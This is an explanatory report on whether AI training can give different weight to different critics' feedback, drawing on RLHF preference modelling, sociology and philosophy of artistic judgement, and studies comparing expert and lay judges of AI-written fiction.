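# Can an AI system learn which critics' feedback to trust?

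## What does it mean to trust some critics more than others in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to define. Nobody has a formula for scoring a short story or a piece of advice, for example, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots, and found that about an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip. Developers of large language models then adopted it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still calls RLHF the dominant way of aligning these models with human preferences. It also notes the growing use of direct preference optimization,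 which trains the language model on the same kind of judgements without a separate scoring model.

A critic, in this report, is any person or model whose judgement of an output is used in training. Raters are critics whom a developer recruits to give these judgements. Training usually gives every judgement the same weight, whoever gave it. Selective trust means giving critics different weight according to evidence about how good their judgement is. People who make things for a living rarely treat all criticism equally. A novelist may follow one editor's note against the advice of a dozen readers because that editor was right about the last book.

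### From a judgement to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four answers gives six preference comparisons, each a judgement that one of two answers is better. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model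 scored these answers instead of the contractors, any flaw in how it combined their opinions could affect every answer.

The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The probability that a critic prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Developers train the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

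The formula has a term for each output but none for the critic. Each entry in Christiano and colleagues' database records two clips and the choice between them. The loss function of Ouyang and colleagues takes a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out its training examples in the same way, although it is about how to weight data from different sources. The omission matters because critics often disagree. Any two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money, so which answer was recorded as better depended in part on which contractor compared them.

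Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that a reward model of this kind represents the average opinion among the people sampled. The algebra is short. Suppose that critic h prefers A with probability p(h), and that each comparison goes to a critic drawn at random. Over many comparisons the fraction of votes for A settles at p̄, the mean of p(h) across the critics. With d for the score difference r(A) − r(B), the average loss on this pair is

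−p̄ log σ(d) − (1 − p̄) log(1 − σ(d)),

which is smallest when σ(d) = p̄. A divided crowd and a uniformly lukewarm one can have the same p̄, and they then yield the same scores. This is pooled feedback: judgements from many critics, combined with equal weight and without regard to who gave them. To tell the critics apart again, Barreto and colleagues attach an anonymous rater number to each record. They do not regard this as a strong requirement, since whoever collects the data has the information already.

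In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when a single set of scores has to cover many outputs, training with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs ranks the outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others. This voting rule counts how often critics prefer an output but ignores how much is at stake for them. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most customers would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the poorer students.

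### Ninety general judges and ten experts

An invented example shows what pooling can do to expertise. A hundred critics compare two poems, A and B. Ninety are general judges, who have no training or standing in the field, and each prefers A with probability 0.6. The other ten are expert judges, who do have such training or standing, and each prefers A with probability 0.15. The pooled probability is

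(90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.555,

so A wins, with a fitted score about 0.22 higher than B's. The experts lean heavily towards B and the general judges only mildly towards A, but there are nine times as many general judges. Asking more people of the same kind does not help. Nine hundred general judges and a hundred experts give 0.555 again, only with less sampling error.

If each expert counts w times as much as a general judge, the pooled probability becomes (54 + 1.5w) / (90 + 10w), which is 0.518 at w = 2 and 0.4875 at w = 3. It falls below one half, and B wins, once w exceeds 9/3.5, or about 2.6. At that point the ten experts hold a little over 22% of the total weight. This arithmetic doesn't show that B is the better poem. Concluding that would require some reason to think the ten experts notice something the other ninety judges miss, and the votes alone may not provide one.

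In practice, training can lose more of the dissent than the formula implies. Developers often reduce several votes to one majority label before training. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets with several raters per pair, and found that the models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed. This happened even when they trained on every individual vote, which in theory should produce a narrow margin for a divided pair. A real network has to generalise from other pairs, so it may not match the theoretical average on each one.

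### Why critics disagree

Whether the ten experts should have more weight depends on why they differ from the ninety. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a list of four causes, which are sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) proposes five sources of trouble, including annotators who don't belong to the population the developer meant to ask. Some of these causes lie in the question. If the instructions are vague or a prompt can mean two things, the developer needs a better question, and reweighting the critics won't help. The causes that lie in the critics themselves are carelessness, unequal knowledge and different taste.

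Carelessness is the simplest reason to trust a rater less. A rater may click through without reading, or may have no opinion but answer because the form requires it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that any response was random. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement from inattention and error as noise, unlike disagreement from people's beliefs and experience. Giving noise less weight is easy to justify, because a random answer carries no information about the output and ignoring it excludes nobody's view. A developer can also look for noise without deciding which output is better, for instance by asking a rater the same question twice.

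Even so, discounting inconsistent raters can change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that have no real preference behind them. When they filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise would be unlikely to shift the mean that far, and they report that the inconsistency was biased in one direction. Some of these raters may not have been careless. People often form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment, and such an opinion can carry some information even if it is unstable.

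When critics differ in knowledge rather than effort, some are better placed to judge than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) stress in *The Expertise Problem* that expertise varies within one person as well as between people, since a critic may be reliable on one part of a task and poor on another. Repeating the question doesn't help, because a confident layman will give the same wrong answer twice. Coyne gives the example of a model's statement about a medication dose. The correct dose does not depend on anyone's opinion, so critics are sources of evidence about it, and a developer has good reason to give priority to those with relevant expertise and perhaps to leave the others out. Ouyang and colleagues applied a mild form of this when they told contractors in general to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. The justification requires a standard that holds independently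 of the critics and some evidence that a given critic is good at meeting it.

The argument is contested when critics differ in taste, as they often do. In the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The team read samples of these pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length came up in 38% and 44% of them, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference and only a minority from mistakes by raters. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, note that even qualified annotators differ systematically in how they define a problem and apply their values, and that a majority label necessarily erases the minority's view.

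Coyne argues that a developer cannot treat critics' judgements as evidence of a right answer when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. He leaves two other roles for critics. They may extend the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge, or they may hold a kind of authority because they represent the wider population. Expertise alone does not earn extra weight in either role. A developer may decide to like what experts like, but the extra weight then reflects the developer's choice, not evidence that experts judge better. Critics' feedback can also be weighted unequally for reasons unrelated to skill. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might count for more.

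In creative work, knowledge and taste are hard to separate. One prompt that Zhang and colleagues classify as aesthetic taste asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. A reader who knows how Carroll built his invented words may have reasons for a preference that another reader lacks, but may also just like one version more, and the vote looks the same either way. People who believe taste can be educated will see the ten experts in the invented example as better informed, while others will see a small group with unusual preferences. Researchers can measure how much real experts and general judges disagree about AI output, but a measured gap would not settle which description is right.

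### Where trust can sit

Developers can first decide which critics to trust when they choose them, before training. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, and Coyne reports that agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. This in effect gives the chosen critics a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero. Jury learning, a method Coyne discusses, allows finer distinctions, but the developer still decides whom to trust by specifying which people or groups should determine a prediction and in what proportion.

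Weights can instead form inside the reward model during training. This requires a record of who gave each judgement, and the usual device is a reliability β for each critic, which multiplies the score difference:

P(critic prefers A to B) = σ(β (r(A) − r(B))).

A critic with a large positive β usually picks the higher-scoring output, one with a β of zero picks at random, and one with a negative β tends to pick the lower-scoring output. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on the comparison as well as the critic, to account for specialisation. *REALM* (2026) learns a related number for each annotator without using correct answers.

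Trust can also be a matter of how the finished model responds to criticism. For example, a user tells a chatbot that its second paragraph is dull, or another model objects to a step in its argument, and the chatbot either revises the text or leaves it alone. It weighs each objection after training, case by case, and can consider the content as well as the source. Of the three arrangements, this is the closest to what the novelist does with an editor's notes.

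Each arrangement needs a way to tell critics who judge well from critics who only agree with the majority. Judging critics by how much they agree with the others would make the ninety general judges in the example look reliable and the ten experts look unreliable, which may be correct. The question is whether an AI system can learn which critics deserve more weight, and what evidence it would need beyond their agreement with one another.

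## How do human artists decide whose criticism counts?

Many artists first decide what sort of person can judge their work. The sociologist Howard Becker described a clear case in *The Professional Dance Musician and His Audience* (1951), based on his own time as a pianist in Chicago dance bands. The musicians called outsiders "squares" and believed they couldn't tell good playing from bad. They resented dancers who tried to tell them what to play. But the squares paid for the evening, so each musician had to decide how far to "go commercial". Playing what the dancers wanted brought steadier work but lost a musician the respect of colleagues, while holding out for jazz had the opposite effect. Becker also found that musicians kept apart from other people, at work and outside it, which made the squares' opinions easier to ignore.

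A musician like this gives nearly all the weight to other musicians' criticism and almost none to the audience's. Ignoring an audience can help the music. Becker's *Jazz Places* describes players in 1930s Kansas City who jammed after paid jobs until seven or eight in the morning. By then the audience had left or no longer cared what it heard, and the players could try out new forms and improvise for longer than a record or a dance set allowed.

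### Work for peers and work for the public

In *The Market of Symbolic Goods*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1971) bases a general theory of the arts on a distinction between two fields. In large-scale production, people make work for the general public and compete for the biggest possible market. In restricted production, they make work for other producers, so their critics are mostly peers who make the same kind of work and are both their best customers and their competitors. The restricted field develops its own criteria of quality. Bourdieu's best indicator of a field's independence is the gap between how the same artists rank by public success and by recognition among peers.

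The gap measures how independent the peers are, not how well they judge. A group of poets could drift a long way from the public by noticing things that other readers miss, or by talking only to one another. Bourdieu gives reasons to worry about the second. He says a writer's or artist's quality exists only through a circle of peers recognising one another. As French literary society withdrew from the reading public after 1830, small "mutual admiration societies" formed, and critics increasingly explained what the artist had intended instead of judging the work. Some artists came to see worldly failure as a sign that they would later be vindicated. An artist who thinks this way can no longer be corrected by a bad reception, because they count it in the work's favour.

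### Criticism of unfinished work

These accounts cover whom artists respect, but artists also have to decide what to do with each comment on a piece. Harrison and Rouse (2015), in *An Inductive Study of Feedback Interactions Over the Course of Creative Projects*, studied how a modern dance group and a team of product designers made these decisions. They used audio and video recordings, interviews and focus groups to study 88 feedback interactions over two years, according to Boston College's summary, *Assessing feedback interactions in a creative setting* (2015).

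The useful conversations tended to follow a pattern in which the critics first found out what the makers were attempting and what they had already tried. The makers explained the history of the piece and where they thought it was going, and at some point admitted that they weren't sure what to do next, which gave the critic an opening to suggest a direction. The makers then responded with what Harrison and Rouse call an "adjustment", refining what they had, or an "excavation", returning to old ideas and changing the work extensively. Some critics told the makers what to do without waiting for an opening. According to Harrison, this never led to big changes. In a later exchange on Inside the Arts' *This Is Not The Art I Am Looking For*, he added that early feedback helped these dancers and designers most when it took the form of a question.

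So a critic's influence depended partly on how the critic behaved while giving feedback, and a fixed weight for each person would miss that. The evidence is limited, though, because Harrison and Rouse tracked how much the work changed, and a big change can make a dance worse. Critics may also have saved blunt instructions for small faults that needed only a small fix. And makers don't always want a verdict. Seering and Mayol (2019), who studied how game developers exchange feedback with peers, note that developers also use it to discover what kind of experience they have created and to get team members to agree.

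### The circus study

Researchers can test whether peers judge better than other people if there is an outcome to check their judgments against. *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) did this with circus acts, where creators invent new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. Berg and two circus veterans collected over 150 videos of acts from around the world, according to an article for Stanford's business school, where Berg worked (Lee, 2016).

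*Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the fullest account of the design. The forecasters were 177 creators, 120 managers, 42 people who did both jobs, and 150 people from outside the circus. Each watched ten videos, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and estimated what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then showed one video to each of 13,248 members of the public. These viewers rated their enjoyment on a seven-point scale and could share the video. They could also give the performers some or all of a small cash bonus they had earned, which served as a rough measure of whether the act would make money.

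Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or lay people did. Managers did no better than lay people overall, and lay people beat them on one measure, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*. People who did both jobs were more accurate than managers but less accurate than creators. In *Run It By Your Peers*, a passage from his book *Originals*, the psychologist Adam Grant writes that peers were about twice as accurate as managers and test audiences at predicting how often viewers would share a video. He also reports that managers were 56% more prone than creators, and test audiences 55% more prone, to rank a strong and novel act at least five places too low out of ten. These percentages are relative, so they don't show how often anyone made the mistake.

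The creators were good critics of their colleagues' acts, but they lost that advantage when they judged their own. In a talk at Stanford, *Six Ways to be an 'Original'* (2017), Grant says that they ranked their own video an average of two places too high in a set of ten.

The managers' poor showing is surprising because, as Lee reports, most of them had been creators themselves. Berg thinks inventing acts keeps people open to unusual ideas, whereas evaluating them encourages people to compare each new act with past successes. He tested this in the laboratory by randomly assigning some participants to think up new products and others to write down criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. The participants who had thought up products were more likely to rank the best idea first. Grant says in his talk that five minutes of brainstorming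 made managers as good as peers, but Lee describes people who took on the role of creator or manager for an experiment. The best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so a participant who simply preferred novelty would have looked like a good judge. This objection applies less to the field study, where some novel acts did badly with the audience.

Berg's only measure was success with the public. A trapeze artist who correctly predicts that a crowd will love an act she finds tacky would count as a good judge. Becker's musicians would have rejected that measure. Still, the result shows that these peers weren't merely expressing private taste, because they knew more about what outsiders would enjoy than a sample of outsiders did.

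### Hume's true judges

Artists who don't accept the audience's verdict have the difficult task of finding another. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume grants that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a property of objects, but he still thinks some tastes are better than others. He says anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem absurd. To explain this, he supposes that certain qualities in a work naturally please people, but that many things can keep a person from feeling that pleasure, just as a man with a fever can't trust his sense of taste.

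A true judge is free of these obstacles. Searle (2017), in a synopsis of the essay, lists Hume's five marks of such a judge as strong sense, delicacy of imagination, practice, comparison and absence of prejudice. Delicacy is the ability to notice every ingredient of a work, including the faint ones. Practice means long experience of the art, and Hume also wants the judge to go through each work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. Comparison requires familiarity with many kinds and degrees of excellence. To be free of prejudice, a judge must set aside friendship or enmity towards the author and consider the audience the work was made for. Strong sense is the reasoning needed to keep prejudice in check and to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Where such judges agree, their verdict is the standard of taste.

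Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume observes that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but that this would have been much harder to prove. A vote among the company would have ranked the kinsmen as the worst tasters present. The key is an anchor, meaning evidence about a critic's quality that does not come from agreement with other critics.

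Critics of Hume have long accused him of circular reasoning. If good art is whatever true judges approve, and people recognise true judges by their approval of good art, then nobody can identify either without already knowing the other. The objection is weaker against some of Hume's marks of a true judge than others. An outsider can check how many plays a critic has seen, or whether she is related to the playwright, without knowing which plays are good. The objection is stronger against delicacy, because nothing in the arts can confirm a critic's perception the way emptying the barrel confirmed what the wine tasters in Hume's story had detected. Hume instead proposes testing people on works and principles that many nations and ages have agreed on. Homer, for example, pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. A bad poet may be popular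 for a time through authority or prejudice, but his reputation fades once foreigners and later generations read him.

This test of time removes much of what distorts contemporary opinion, including envy, which Hume says has too much place in a "narrow circle". It still partly depends on critics, since teachers, publishers and translators influence which books later generations read. It also takes far too long to help directly with a new poem. At best it helps indirectly, by showing which critics appreciate the old masterpieces and so might be worth hearing on new work.

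The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002), asked why anyone else should care what Hume's judges like. A reader who enjoys Ogilby gets no less pleasure because a more refined reader prefers Milton. Levinson's answer relies on the test of time. Works that have lasted show how rewarding art can be, and people who can appreciate them are well placed to find other works that can be similarly rewarding. An ordinary reader can therefore use their preferences to look for experiences she might value more than those she has now. This answer works for a reader who could learn to enjoy Milton and would think it worth the effort. For a writer, the intended audience also matters, so someone who writes airport thrillers has good reason to listen to people who read them, whatever Hume's judges would think of the book.

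### Choosing between experts

An artist who values expertise may still hear two apparent experts disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could rationally choose between them while remaining a novice. He defines an expert as someone who has substantially more true beliefs and fewer false ones in a field than most people do, and who can use this knowledge to answer new questions. A reputation for expertise is not enough. Goldman sets aside practical skills such as playing the violin, and his definition assumes that there are truths in the field to know. It therefore applies more clearly when an editor says that readers will guess the murderer by chapter three than when she says that the prose is lifeless.

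Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence available to the novice:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including through degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past records.

He considers the last of these perhaps the best, because anybody may eventually be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess in advance. A novice who can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens. One objection in the later literature is that using this evidence well requires expertise. A novice may not know which credentials mean anything, or may mistake a fluent debater for a knowledgeable one.

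Most working artists have some expertise, so their situation is closer to what Goldman calls the expert/expert problem, in which specialists assess each other. He describes it using the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on other scientists whom she has already checked in this way. An artist can do the same by noticing which colleagues see what she sees in someone else's finished film, then asking them, or people they recommend, about her own.

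### Good judgement or a shared mistake

Calibration has a weakness: it depends on the opinions the artist starts with. If she has a blind spot, the colleagues who pass her test will tend to share it, and so will the people they vouch for. She soon has a circle of trusted critics who agree with her and with each other, and their agreement feels like confirmation. Given Berg's finding about self-assessment, the problem is worse when she tests critics by their response to her own work, because that is the work she is most likely to overrate, and she will tend to favour people who overrate it too.

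Goldman's treatment of agreement explains why the size of such a circle proves little. Let H be the claim that a scene will confuse readers, and suppose that critics X and Y both assert it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H are then the prior odds multiplied by two ratios:

P(X says H | H true) / P(X says H | H false), and

P(Y says H | X says H, H true) / P(Y says H | X says H, H false).

The second ratio measures how much evidence Y adds once X's judgment is known. If Y always repeats X, both probabilities in the ratio are one and Y adds nothing. If critics are right 70% of the time, whether or not H is true, and the starting odds are even, one critic who endorses H raises its probability to 0.70. Three who endorse it independently raise it to about 0.93, but a leader and any number of loyal followers raise it only to 0.70. Followers add some evidence if they would sometimes disagree when the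 leader was wrong. Bourdieu's account of how harshly closed artistic communities condemn unorthodox work suggests that such disagreement may be uncommon there.

The circus study is the best evidence that peers as a group deserve some trust, because the public's reactions came from outside the group. But Berg compared kinds of people at one time, and neither he nor Harrison and Rouse followed individual artists to see whether they got better at choosing whom to consult. Some novelists plausibly learn from experience to follow one editor, but these studies don't show how many do, or how often their confidence in the editor is justified.

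### The evidence artists can use

An artist who wants to avoid joining such a circle can start with the critic's reasons. Hume describes how a good critic might convince a bad one without appealing to authority. The good critic states a general principle of the art, illustrates it with examples that the bad critic admits work on him, and shows that it also applies to the disputed passage. An artist can follow such an argument even from a stranger, and can reject a weak one from a famous critic. Reasons also let the artist agree with a critic about a problem but reject the proposed fix. A reader may be right that the middle of a novel drags but wrong that it needs a car chase. Written criticism also gives a language model reasons to work with, while a bare vote gives none.

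Motives matter because peers are often rivals or friends. In Bourdieu's account, peers compete for the same recognition they give each other, so their praise and hostility may have causes other than the work. The managers Berg studied had a different incentive, according to Grant. A manager suffers publicly for backing a failure, but nobody learns about the good act he turned down. An artist who knows this can give a rejection from a cautious producer less weight than one from someone with nothing to lose.

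A critic's standing is easy to observe but can mislead. The circus managers had seniority, and most had experience as creators, yet they were only about as good as members of the public at predicting how an audience would react. A record of the critic's past judgements is usually more informative, if someone has kept one. It should contain what the critic said before the outcome was known, because almost everyone can explain a hit afterwards, and it should include the works the critic dismissed. Algorithms that weight critics can use the same kind of record.

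The last kind of evidence is what happened when the artist took the advice. This evidence is weaker than it feels, because it comes from very few cases and the artist never sees how the other version would have done. A novel may sell well after an editor's cuts because of the cuts, because of its cover, or despite both. Berg found a related problem among the circus creators, whose advantage over managers weakened when their own poor ideas had succeeded with audiences anyway. INSEAD Knowledge's article, by the editor of the journal that published the study, describes the effect more broadly, as poor judgement among creators with a strong record of success, and suggests overconfidence as the cause. Berg's narrower wording points to undeserved success. A performer whose weak act was a hit may learn the wrong lesson about what works and put more trust in whoever told her to perform it.

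## How far do expert and general judges of AI output disagree?

Trained writers and other readers can disagree about which of two texts is better even when neither group knows who wrote them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers and 516 general readers to judge the same pairs of short literary passages, one by a person and one by an AI model. They ran the study to inform a legal dispute about copyright, but it also measures the kind of gap assumed in the invented example of ninety general judges and ten experts.

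The experts came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. The general readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain without specialised literary training, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The experts also wrote the human passages, so they judged work by their peers, though never their own.

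### The same passages, two verdicts

Each passage imitated an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. A writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of one further passage, then wrote that passage in the author's voice in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded by newer models, worked from the same instructions. There were 50 authors and three writers for each, which made 150 pairs. Three experts and 19 general readers compared each pair. For quality, they chose the better piece of writing. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation.

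The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, not that they chose it eight times as often. The table gives each odds ratio with its 95% confidence interval, the AI passage's share of choices, and the agreement within each group. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the shares for the fine-tuned model, and the other shares follow from the formula.

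| AI text | Question | Judges | Odds ratio (95% interval) | AI chosen | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Expert | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | Expert | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Expert | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 0.67 |
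| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | Expert | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% | 0.26 |

When the models worked from a prompt alone, experts chose the human passage nearly three times out of four. General readers leaned towards the AI passage on quality and had no clear preference on style. These averages are close to those in the invented example. If ninety general judges and ten experts voted at the measured rates for quality, the AI passage would get an expected 54% of the votes. Each expert's vote would have to count about 2.8 times as much as a general judge's to produce an expected tie.

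Experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did. Kappa (κ) is zero when judges agree no more often than chance and one when they always agree. On the quality of prompted text, the kappas correspond to roughly 77% agreement between any two experts and 55% between any two general readers, which is little better than tossing a coin. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this because they thought general readers' tastes would vary. Carelessness could also explain the low agreement. The researchers required written explanations and excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but that is too short to read two 450-word passages properly, so someone who skimmed them could still have passed. The experts' higher agreement doesn't prove that they judged better, since people who attend similar programmes may learn the same preferences.

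### After training on an author's books

The lower half of the table comes from a second experiment. The team bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the original list and cut them into short excerpts. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The training data left out the passages that the human writers had imitated. Each copy wrote one passage, which the team paired with each of the three human imitations of that author. Three experts and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 pairs.

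Both groups now preferred the AI. The gap between the groups on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12, but remained statistically significant. With all readers combined, the AI won more than half the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors, so this preference did not depend on a few authors who were easy to copy.

This is partly because fine-tuning removed habits that experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more machine-like, while general readers' choices depended much less on that score. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect among experts before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

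That leaves most of the experts' aversion unexplained. They may have noticed faults that the researchers didn't measure, or they may have recognised the writing as AI-generated and rated it lower for that reason. The blog post *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* raises the second possibility, noting that many writers don't want AI to automate their work and that this could influence even those who try to be impartial. The reversal after fine-tuning fits both explanations, because fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the clues that AI wrote the text.

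The two experiments differed in other ways besides the fine-tuning. The second used one model instead of three, and only living authors. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. The readers made thousands of judgements, but of only 30 AI passages. Even so, the change in the experts' verdict is large enough to matter for selective trust. How much the experts disagreed with general readers depended heavily on the text, so a weighting of their feedback that suited the prompted passages might not suit the fine-tuned ones.

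### The reasons each group gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) should not count as independent evidence, because it has the same 28 writers, numbers of pairs, ethics approval and range of agreement among experts as the first paper. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted pairs and AI writing in 62.2% of fine-tuned pairs. These percentages are more extreme than the first paper's partly because they count the majority verdict on each pair, which usually magnifies a group's leaning. With 131 general judges, five to a pair, it found no significant difference between experts and general judges after fine-tuning. The analysis with 516 readers did find one, and is the better guide on this point because it kept every vote.

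The second paper also includes the judges' written explanations. General judges often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and what an image contributed to the theme. Two experts independently criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

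Expert and general judges differ most clearly when they read the same pair of passages. In one pair about a character called Kant, an expert praised the second passage because its odd, internet-influenced narration let the reader hear Kant's own voice. A general judge had to reread that passage and preferred the first, which used simpler language. Both noticed that the second passage was conversational and unusual, but only the expert counted this in its favor.

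These explanations show the reasons the judges could put into words, which may not be the reasons for their choices. All the experts had taught undergraduate writing classes, so they had practice giving reasons. They also earned $75 or $100 for ten comparisons, while the general readers in the larger analysis earned about $15 an hour, and the higher pay may have led the experts to read more carefully. Experts did not always apply their own standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and told them which passages AI had written. One then worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

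### Why studies of AI fiction conflict

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI fiction is as good as human fiction. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) investigated whether differences between readers could explain this. They reanalysed five datasets with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students in one dataset preferred the AI text 57.59% of the time. Literature students preferred it 22.95% of the time, and literary experts in two other datasets preferred it 13.12% and 2.16% of the time.

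They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varies. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict from the differences in these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then sorted the readers into two groups according to which features were most useful for predicting their choices, without using any information about their backgrounds. One group turned out to be mostly lay readers and the other mostly critics and professional writers. Literature students were divided between them.

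Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability were more useful for predicting the lay readers' choices. These readers seemed to like elaborate prose as long as it stayed easy to read. The range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion mattered more for the experts. The stories they favoured were less cheerful on average and moved less predictably from one sentence to the next. These preferences broadly match the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected, although Marco and colleagues relied on ratings instead of explanations.

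The reanalysis is weakened by using datasets that differ in their texts as well as their readers. The business students compared film synopses by average writers with those of a small model trained for the task. The experts who almost never preferred AI compared stories from the *New Yorker* with the output of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Stronger human writing could explain much of the fall in preference for AI from 57.59% to 2.16%, and the features that predict a reader's choices also depend on which stories the reader saw. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, both groups read the same pairs, so it is better evidence that the groups differ. Marco and colleagues offer a plausible account of how they differ.

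### Strange phrases and public votes

Expert and public preferences may differ on unusual language. Researchers sometimes measure a text's originality by its n-gram novelty, which is high when its sequences of words rarely occur in a huge collection of other text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this measure against the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages closely and marked whether particular expressions were original, made sense, and fitted their context. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% of judgements were that the expression was not creative. One rejected expression, by GPT-5, described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs".

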